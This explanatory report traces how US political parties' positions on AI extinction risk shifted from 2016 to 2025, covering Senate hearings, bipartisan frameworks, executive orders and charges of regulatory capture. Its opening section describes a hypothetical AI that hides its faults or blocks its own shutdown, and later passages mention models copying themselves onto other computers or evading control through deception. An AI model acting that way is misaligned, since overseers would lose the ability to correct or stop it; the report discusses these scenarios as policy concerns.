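# How US Political Parties Changed Their Positions on AI Extinction Risk, and Why Such Positions Can Change Quickly

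## The extinction claim and the rival ways of presenting it before 2023

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers argued about it for decades before American politicians took much interest. In 2023, as well-known scientists and company heads signed public warnings, members of both main US parties began to treat it as a policy issue. By mid-2026, views in Congress largely followed party lines, with Democrats more alarmed than Republicans. In September 2026, President Donald Trump, a Republican, called the concern a hoax and a conspiracy against the AI industry. Any explanation of such a quick change has to start with how few commitments either party had made on the issue before 2023.

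### What the claim is

The argument is that several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, and that such a system could out-plan the people in charge of it, much as a chess program beats the programmers who wrote it. Engineers train a modern system by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well on many examples, rather than writing its goals line by line. A system can score well in training and still pursue a goal nobody intended when it meets new situations. When ordinary software goes wrong, people notice and switch it off, but a system more capable than its operators might conceal the fault or block the shutdown, because it could not achieve its aim if they switched it off.

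A very powerful AI system could kill people without hating them, as a side effect of rearranging the world for its own ends. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compared humanity to an ant colony on a building site, where construction workers kill large numbers of ants because the ants are in the way. People are also vulnerable to changes in their environment because they need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air and a steady food supply.

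In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if it would transform the world in ways people could not stop, and they ask how anyone could come to deploy one that humanity would not survive. The developers might not realise how powerful it is or will become after release. They might know that but wrongly believe that its aims are compatible with human survival. Someone might steal it, release it by accident, or release it on purpose out of malice or indifference. There might also be no single team responsible, as when one group's system picks up a missing ability from an algorithm that another group has published. Competition makes most of these more likely, because a team that fears losing has a reason to move effort from safety to speed.

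Researchers disagree widely about the odds, and a sceptic can reject any step of the argument. In 2015 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft told the BBC that he didn't expect people to lose control of such systems: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." Gizmodo contrasted his remark with the worries of Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, and the physicist Stephen Hawking. In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* still described three separate views of AI's trajectory and included a section on why they diverge. Because there are no past cases to count, a senator who wants to know whether the claim is true mostly has to decide whom to trust, and the way somebody presents the claim can strongly influence that decision.

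### Four frames

In Robert Entman's standard definition, from 1993, framing means selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more prominent to promote a particular definition of the problem, its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy (reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*). Researchers can look for frames systematically, as *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) did by searching about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments for talk of AI and work, then coding how speakers diagnosed the problem and what response they offered.

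Four frames recur in the American argument about extinction.

| Frame | The problem | Who is to blame | What policy follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A danger to everyone | People may lose control of AI, and everyone could die | Developers who build faster than they can make safe, and governments that let them | Mandatory safety tests, licences, a pause or a ban on the most dangerous systems, treaties |
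| A race with China | A rival government could take the lead in a decisive technology | China, and anyone at home who slows American companies down | Few restrictions on US developers, public investment, limits on what China can buy |
| A bid for favourable rules | Large companies spread fear to obtain rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford | The leading AI companies | No licensing; protection for start-ups and for freely shared models |
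| A hoax | Somebody invented the danger, and the harm comes from believing it | Those who gain money or power from the alarm | Repeal of safety rules, and perhaps action against the people who spread the warnings |

The second row is the China-race argument and the third is the charge of regulatory capture. The capture charge is based on compliance costs. A company with thousands of employees can afford a licence or an audit that a company with ten may not be able to afford, so a strict rule can protect the large firms it appears to burden.

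Only the hoax claim directly contradicts the extinction claim. Someone can believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and still want the US to build it first, because they think a Chinese project would take less care. Companies can also exploit a real danger. So a politician can move from the first frame to the second or third by changing emphasis, without changing any beliefs about the technology, and the move need not look like a reversal.

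The frames also overlap in practice. In a 2023 statement reproduced by Vote Smart, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected to licences and mandatory assessments as unworkable for start-ups and complained that "fearmongering around AI" had made people accept them. He also warned that rules born of fear would make the country less competitive against China, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*. This is the China-race argument with parts of the other two added. It stops well short of the full hoax claim, because Cruz did not, in those passages, accuse the large companies of stirring up the fear, and he allowed that AI carried some risks, though he had "a hard time viewing them as existential". People can also suspect the motives of those who play down a risk, since doubt is as useful to an industry as alarm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades promoting uncertainty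 about smoking and cancer to keep regulators away.

### Cues, votes and the American machinery

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that shows supporters what the party's position is. For example, when a president calls a warning a hoax, a supporter who has never thought about it learns what their side is supposed to think. Salience is how much an issue matters to voters when they decide how to vote. A person can tell a pollster that AI may end humanity and then choose a candidate based on grocery prices. The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two parties' supporters (or of liberals and conservatives) who hold a view. If 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans wanted a pause in AI development, the gap would be 15 points.

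Party leaders seldom signal positions on issues that few voters care about, so voters get few cues on those issues. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), an experiment with politically slanted chatbots, suggests that this lack of cues may explain why some participants' opinions on obscure topics did not match their party's. This was a conjecture about an awkward result, and the experiment did not test it. The conjecture does fit AI risk before 2023, when a voter would have had trouble finding any party line to follow.

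A president can direct federal agencies by executive order without a vote in Congress, but only by using powers that the Constitution or existing statutes already give the president. The next president can revoke the order on the first day in office, so a safety policy that rests on it can end when the other party wins the White House. A statute lasts longer but is much harder to obtain, because both chambers of Congress must pass it and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a determined minority.

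States also make their own laws, unless a federal measure preempts them by blocking states from making or enforcing those laws. In June 2025, Republicans in Congress wanted to include a pause on state AI laws in a budget bill. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote that the provision "threatens to undo all the work states have done" to protect their citizens from misuse of AI, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025). By then, the Senate parliamentarian had ruled that the provision could stay in the bill if its conditions applied only to $500 million in grants, so it would have pressured states through funding. Congress eventually passed the bill without the provision.

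Preemption matters a great deal for extinction risk because the rules on it are mostly in state law. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that Congress had stalled while states passed laws covering, among other things, what developers must do to try to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. If Congress blocked those laws without replacing them, developers would have almost no legal duty to try to prevent one.

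Midterm elections come halfway through a president's four-year term. Voters choose all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. The president is not on the ballot but can lose control of Congress. Members seeking re-election have to decide how closely to follow the president's positions. The most recent midterms took place on 3 November 2026.

### What politicians said before 2023

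Near the end of his presidency, Barack Obama, a Democrat, guest-edited an issue of Wired and discussed AI with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, in an interview that appeared on 12 October 2016, according to MIT News. Obama treated machines that outgrow their makers as science fiction, referring to *The Matrix*. According to Inverse, he said his impression from his science advisers was that the world was "still a reasonably long way away from that".

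His administration set out the reasoning that same month in the Executive Office of the President's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. A committee of officials described how AI might design better AI until people could no longer understand or control it. In the dystopian version, people would at best lose control of their future and at worst die out. The committee advised that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". Its members thought that AI with the full range of human abilities was at least decades off, although they noted that expert estimates ran from 2030 to centuries away. They also argued that the best policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and fund research on longer-term problems. This second argument depends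 on the first. A government can follow the same policies whether or not it believes the warning while dangerous systems are decades away, but if it does believe the warning, it may want to stop companies from building such systems once they are close.

Congress held its first hearing devoted solely to AI on 30 November 2016. Cruz chaired it, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, was the subcommittee's senior minority member. In his opening remarks, published by his office as *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, Cruz made an early version of the China-race argument, saying that ceding leadership to China, Russia or others would put the US at a technological disadvantage and could harm national security. Extinction came up only in passing. Cruz mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, and asked whether Musk was right to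 fear that developers were "summoning the demon", according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016). The witnesses, among them Horvitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, saw no imminent threat, and Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University called the systems of the day "idiot savants" at best. But all of them agreed that it was time to start thinking about the problem.

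On 15 July 2017 Musk told governors from both parties at a National Governors Association meeting that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". He wanted AI regulated in advance because "by the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it's too late". Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, reported his argument that regulators have to make every team pause at once, because a company that slows down alone will hear from its shareholders that a competitor is moving faster. Critch and Krueger later described the same race problem.

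Some of the politicians present doubted that it was wise to regulate a technology still in development, according to WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017), an NPR report. The report also cited an accusation, which the journalist Maureen Dowd had recorded earlier that year, that Musk's warnings were part of a sales strategy and served his brand more than the world. Some people were already attributing warnings of AI catastrophe to commercial motives six years before Congress took the warnings seriously, and this view was not yet associated with either party.

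Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign provides some evidence of why politicians avoided the topic while campaigning. In her memoir *What Happened* (2017), published after she lost to Trump, the Democratic candidate wrote that visits to Silicon Valley during the campaign had left her more alarmed each time, and that her staff "lived in fear" that she would start talking about "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa. "Maybe I should have," she added. Her account suggests that her advisers thought the subject could only lose her votes, though one anecdote from one campaign is weak evidence.

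Congress took an interest in AI even while it was silent on extinction. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted 173 pieces of legislation in the 2019–2020 Congress that focused on AI or contained language about it. The count includes every kind of AI bill, so it cannot show how many members had extinction in mind. In 2020, Critch and Krueger warned that the topic could become politicised, citing the party divide over climate change.

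The only legislation on extinction from these years was bipartisan. Senator Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Peters introduced a bill in June 2022 that would require the government to study threats to civilisation as a whole. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) records that one more senator from each party cosponsored the bill, and that the committee approved it by voice vote with six Democrats and four Republicans present. In the committee's announcement of the vote, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, Portman cited the COVID-19 pandemic as proof that the country was unready for rare disasters, and named "runaway uses of emerging technology like artificial intelligence" among those to come. The committee's report more cautiously described AI as a "potential emerging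 risk" and referred to people abusing the technology, which is a different danger from a system escaping control.

A version of the bill became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The text in the U.S. Code defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and "emerging technologies" as examples of threats, but does not name AI. The law requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment and report to Congress within a year, then every ten years. The research institute RAND carried out the first assessment and included AI as one of six threats (RAND, 2024).

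The Congressional Budget Office found no private-sector mandates in the committee's bill, and the law that followed called for a study. Senators of both parties were willing to look into human extinction when doing so required nothing of AI companies. Nobody had yet asked them to agree to rules that would cost a company money or slow one down.

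## March 2023 to mid-2024: both parties take up extinction risk as a policy matter

Senators first talked seriously about licensing AI companies in May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT. Teachers had raised the early alarm, worried that pupils would use it to cheat. Concern then spread to false information, copyright and jobs (Fortune, 2023), and by early May it had led to a White House meeting with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company heads. Very little of this concern was about extinction. But politicians could now try the technology themselves. Before a Senate hearing that month, one senator had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of Garth Brooks, and another senator's staff had found that it had made up the address of a polling place.

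### Two public warnings

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released the GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale dangers from technology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. The letter raised propaganda and lost jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization", so people could sign it without believing that AI might kill anyone. More than 31,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. Among the signatories, the institute highlighted Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple.

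The second warning, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, came on 30 May. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had played down the danger in 2015, also signed. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was the only member of Congress among the leading names.

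The statement asked for no particular policy, which probably made it easier to sign, since supporters could favour a pause, licensing or more money for research. The organisers wanted to show worried experts how many others shared their concern. Politicians could also cite the well-known people who had signed.

### The Senate hearings of May and July 2023

On 16 May, two weeks before that statement appeared, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Altman. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The transcript in the Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) shows how easily the discussion moved away from extinction. Blumenthal read out an earlier remark of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman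 might have meant the effect on jobs, his own biggest nightmare. Altman answered the question about jobs. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, told Blumenthal that he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways, but he did not describe any of them.

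John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, made the bluntest mention of extinction. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology, on purpose or by accident, "to kill all of us". He also asked them to assume that Congress did not understand AI and might damage it by regulating too eagerly, then asked what rules they would write. Altman proposed outside audits, an agency to license the most capable systems, and safety tests, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers.

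Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had already argued for that kind of agency. He said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and that an AI company should likewise risk losing its licence if it did harm. Altman and Marcus agreed. Christina Montgomery of IBM was the only witness to oppose a new agency; she wanted existing regulators to police particular uses of AI. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them".

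Thirteen senators attended, four of them Republicans, and much of the questioning was about elections, songwriters' royalties and local newspapers. Senator Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, but his questions were about the manipulation of voters and consumers. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), from his office, put election integrity and company liability in its headline.

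The second hearing, on 25 July, dealt with loss of control much more directly. Seven companies had just made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, which Blumenthal welcomed but called "unspecific and unenforceable". In the transcript, a second volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he listed "potentially even human extinction" among the dangers. He wanted an agency that would write rules and fund research into countermeasures against, for example, a system that resisted being switched off.

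Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the senators that AI might threaten humanity in the long term, once systems became truly autonomous, but he spent most of his opening remarks on the nearer danger of biological weapons. Anthropic had found that AI tools could already supply some of the specialist knowledge needed to make them, though unreliably, and he saw a substantial risk that the tools would fill in all the missing steps within two or three years. Bengio was more worried about losing control of superhuman systems. He calculated that good regulation might make a "rogue AI" about 100 times less likely, but did not explain how he got that figure. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted the government to force companies to withdraw any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. He argued that a company that might go out of business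 after a recall would have a strong reason to understand how its system worked.

Amodei also used the race with China to argue for regulation. He said that if the US kept advanced chips away from its adversaries, it would have "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies".

Hawley wanted enforceable rules as much as Blumenthal did, but for different reasons. He said his priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, and his "true nightmare" was a world in which a few corporations controlled AI and answered to nobody. They could therefore work together on licensing without agreeing about extinction, and Hawley's support did not commit any Republican to the extinction claim. Only five senators attended, including Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, who warned that if Congress did not act soon, "we could decay into not just partisanship but inaction".

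### Frameworks, forums and an executive order

Over the next year and a half, officials from both parties produced plans for the most capable AI systems. Most of these plans named specific kinds of misuse but did not mention extinction.

| Action | Who acted | Dangers named |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | One Democrat, one Republican | Harm to consumers and children, threats to national security; not extinction |
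| Executive order, October 2023 | President Joe Biden, a Democrat | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber misuse, and AI that evades human control; not extinction |
| Eighth Senate forum, December 2023 | Two Democrats, two Republicans | "Doomsday scenarios" |
| Framework on extreme risks, April 2024 | Two Republicans, one Democrat, one independent | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear misuse; not extinction |
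| House task force report, December 2024 | 12 Republicans, 12 Democrats | Biological, chemical and nuclear threats, among many other subjects; no chapter on extinction |

One probable reason for the pattern is that government departments already dealt with pathogens, nuclear material and hacking, so they could take on rules about misuse, but no department existed to deal with an AI that escaped control.

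Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023, and Blumenthal called it the first tough blueprint for "real, enforceable AI protections" (Inside Privacy, 2023). A company building a sophisticated general-purpose model would need a licence from an independent oversight body. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* gives GPT-4 as an example of such a model, so the rule would have covered a product already on the market. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, listed the other four parts as legal liability, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of the year, but AGORA still recorded the framework as a proposal in September 2024.

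Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate majority, organised nine closed meetings with outside experts. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* lists his fellow hosts as Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The eighth meeting, on 6 December 2023, was about preventing doomsday scenarios. Schumer set aside an hour for long-term risks and another for solutions (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). Axios (2023) reported that the guest list included the trade union federation AFL-CIO, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction.

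The participants disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) called the fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* pointed out that people had often greeted new technologies with claims that humanity would destroy itself. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, Schumer told reporters that the panellists had taken a calmer approach than many AI experts.

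The points of agreement in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023) were mild: AI carried both immediate and long-term risks, and competition among developers of open-source AI might help with safety under some conditions. In May 2024 the four hosts published a roadmap in which they asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and left most of the rule-writing to Senate committees.

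Biden's order of 30 October 2023 had more immediate force. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros, counting each addition or multiplication as one operation) had to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. No model publicly known at the time had reached 10²⁶, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. The rule required only reporting, so a company could still release a model that did badly in the tests. The order listed evading human control through deception among the abilities that made a model worrying, which is the closest it came to the extinction claim. President Trump revoked the order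 on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

In April 2024, two Republican senators, Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, went further, together with Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent who sits with the Democrats. Their framework started from the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It would have required sellers of large amounts of computing power to report big purchases, and developers to get a licence before releasing a model. So six months before the 2024 election, two Republican senators supported licensing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) because of possible mass-casualty attacks.

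In February 2024, the House leaders of both parties set up a task force led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement. According to NOTUS, the task force's 253-page report contained 85 recommendations, and Don Beyer, a Democratic member, said "all 24 of us co-sponsored" them. The report had chapters on subjects from agriculture to health care, but none on extinction or loss of human control. It came closest in a chapter on open models, which anyone can download and run. That chapter advised Congress to evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in light of AI's abilities, and found little evidence so far for restricting open models. Because the report needed the agreement of 24 members, it was always likely to leave out the most disputed danger, even with Lieu as co-chair.

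### What drove the interest

Expert warnings explain the timing best. Hawley told the May hearing that it could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Bengio told senators that systems like ChatGPT had led him and other leading researchers to shorten their estimates of how long AI would take to match human intelligence, from decades or even centuries to between a few years and a few decades. Blumenthal also described pressure from the public. He said the word he kept hearing in Connecticut and around the country was "scary", and that people fixed on the image of a machine out of control however much he talked about cures for disease.

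The companies' requests for regulation are harder to interpret. Altman asked for licences in a market that OpenAI led, which fits the charge of regulatory capture, and Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials to soften their AI law. But the industry was divided, and IBM objected to a new agency. The two senators who worked hardest for licensing were very suspicious of the industry. Blumenthal warned that agencies often "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate", and he wanted private citizens to be able to sue as a check on that. Hawley questioned Amodei at length about Google's stake in Anthropic. Lobbying may well have made licensing the favoured remedy, but it does not explain well why these two senators took up the issue.

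Policy fellowships caused a separate controversy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks. It paid them through a group called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had worried about AI catastrophe for years, and critics said the fellows were steering Congress towards distant dangers and licensing rules that would favour the leading AI companies. Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other technology companies were helping to fund a different group of AI fellows in the Senate.

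It is easier to find out who pays staff members than what they changed. Fellows who already knew the arguments could help a worried office produce a draft quickly, which may have influenced the frameworks. They are less likely to have prompted Kennedy's question or Graham's comparison with nuclear power.

### The objection that extinction talk distracts from present harms

In 2023 the main objection to this focus on extinction risk was that it took attention from harms AI was already causing. The objection came mostly from people on the left concerned with discrimination, working conditions and corporate power. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the critics, quotes a Nature editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics added that talk of extinction suited technology companies, since a speculative future danger draws scrutiny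 away from the products they sell now.

Leading Democrats found this argument appealing. In a speech in London on 1 November 2023, as Britain opened a summit on the safety of frontier AI, Vice President Kamala Harris described an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She wanted governments to address the full range of AI's dangers, including those that could threaten humanity. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, likewise wrote in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments should confront the threat to human existence while they dealt with misinformation and malicious use.

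Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether worry about one kind of AI risk crowds out worry about another. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the US and 1,500 in the UK. Participants were split into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short lead texts, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and the fourth read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in wording would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

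The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm also rose slightly, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In every group of the third experiment, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely.

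In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. The third experiment instead found a small, statistically insignificant rise of 0.11 points. Any distraction effect on individuals is probably small, but these figures don't rule one out.

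The experiments also tested something narrower than the critics' complaint. Hoes and Gilardi drew participants from an online survey panel, balanced them for ideology and gender, and showed them five headlines once, whereas a senator hears from experts, lobbyists and constituents for months. A voter can worry about two things as easily as one, but a committee has a limited number of hearings and a research agency has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

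The Senate record only partly supports the critics on that point. At the July 2023 hearing, the one most concerned with loss of control, senators also asked about fake election videos, telephone scams, musicians' pay, and Kenyan contractors who earned as little as $1.46 an hour screening violent text for ChatGPT. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework included both licences for the largest models and protections for children and consumers. Neither had become law by the time the task force reported.

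## July 2024 to December 2025: Republican leaders turn against safety rules and part of their party objects

At a campaign rally in late 2023, soon after Joe Biden signed his AI order, Donald Trump promised to repeal it, according to Defense One (2024). Over the next few months he also told interviewers that AI was dangerous and scary. Both positions predate the Republican Party's 2024 platform, so his later hostility to safety rules was less of a reversal than the interview quotations alone suggest.

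### What Trump said about AI in 2024

In February 2024 Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business asked Trump about central bank digital currencies. He called them very dangerous, then volunteered that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there of anything", because there was "no real solution" to it. The Hill reported that his example was a fake video in which he appeared to endorse a product.

On 13 June Trump talked about AI for nearly six minutes on the podcast of Logan Paul, a YouTuber, mostly about fakes. He imagined a false video of a president announcing that 13 nuclear missiles would land in under 13 minutes, and a rival government striking back because it had no time to check. TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War* reports that he had asked Elon Musk whether Russia or China could tell that such a video was fake, and that Musk had said there was no way. Trump then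 mentioned people who think that AI "takes over the human race", which is the extinction claim or something close to it. He added that AI was powerful stuff and "let's see how it all works out". When a host asked what would happen once it became super AI, he replied, "Super duper AI."

The blogger Zvi transcribed the clip in *AI #69* and found it encouraging because Trump had treated an AI takeover as a normal thing to worry about and had said that people must be careful. But Trump attributed the idea to other people and did not say whether he agreed, so we can safely conclude only that he had heard the claim and did not mock it. He was much more definite that the US had to "take the lead over China" and that this would require enormous amounts of electricity.

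He also said that "super geniuses" in San Francisco had shown him the technology and given his campaign $12 million. Later that month he appeared on the All-In podcast, whose co-host David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had held a fundraising dinner for him at home. Gizmodo reported that Trump had learned at the dinner that AI companies "need electricity at levels that nobody's ever experienced before". Zvi noticed that nobody in the Paul interview had mentioned regulation, except as an obstacle to power generation.

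### From the platform to the Action Plan

The Republican Party (2024) released its platform on 8 July. Its chapter on the economy has two sentences on AI, between passages on cryptocurrency and space travel. Republicans promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which they accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". They supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" and did not mention any danger from AI itself.

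That order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. It had also led to guidance on the government's own use of AI, for instance in deciding who gets benefits, and to rules against discrimination by AI in health programmes. A Republican who disliked the anti-discrimination policies could get rid of them only by revoking the whole order or removing parts of it. Trump had promised to revoke it, so the reporting rule could be scrapped without anyone having to argue that it was a bad idea.

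Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, blamed Biden for the party split. He said in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* that so much unilateral action had "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed the bipartisan momentum in Congress. The timing only partly supports this. House leaders of both parties set up their AI task force four months after Biden's order, and two Republicans, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, proposed licences for frontier AI two months after that. But the order did give Trump a Biden AI policy to campaign against.

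In January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's executive order on AI, Trump signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and required an action plan within 180 days. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach to foreign leaders at a summit in Paris. Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR that the summit was the third in a series governments had started to discuss AI safety. Vance began by saying that he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that the future would be won with reliable power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned America's allies against partnerships with authoritarian regimes that export cheap, subsidised technology, an obvious reference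 to China. He also refused to sign the summit's final statement, Deseret News (2025) reported. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the speech as "a much-needed paradigm shift".

In June the Commerce Department changed the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration published its plan, titled *Winning the Race*, on 23 July. The All-In hosts helped to stage the launch, where Vance said that "if we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders" (Fortune, 2025). Sacks was by then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

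The plan kept some safety work. It described the inner workings of frontier systems as poorly understood and proposed research on how to interpret and control them. It also called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised the sections on safety testing but asked for strict export controls and transparency standards, which it considered missing. The plan kept the testing because it could help the United States compete with China, but dropped any suggestion that the government might have to slow a company down.

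None of this answered the extinction claim. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, an American one is as dangerous as a Chinese one, and hurrying to build it first makes things worse. The race argument answers that concern only if one thinks control is fairly easy, the danger is far off, or a Chinese developer would be much more careless. Vance argued for none of these in Paris and instead changed the subject, which is much easier for a politician than winning the argument.

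Even companies that worried about catastrophe began to present their requests as ways to beat China. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House for tighter controls on chip exports and for federal testing of models where national security was at stake (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). Dario Amodei had told senators in 2023 that chip controls would give the US time to impose rigorous standards on its own companies. The administration in 2025 did not want such standards, so chip controls were easier to argue for.

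### The charge of regulatory capture

AI investors had also given Republican leaders a reason to distrust the people warning about AI. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in AI start-ups, applied an old idea from economics about "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI. Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen compared sincere believers in AI risk to the Baptists and the heads of leading AI companies to the bootleggers, and thought that the bootleggers usually get what they want.

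Vance made this argument in Paris, saying that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who "already have an incumbent advantage in the market". When a large company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had worked with Richard Blumenthal on licensing, also distrusted large technology companies but had concluded that Congress should regulate them more strictly.

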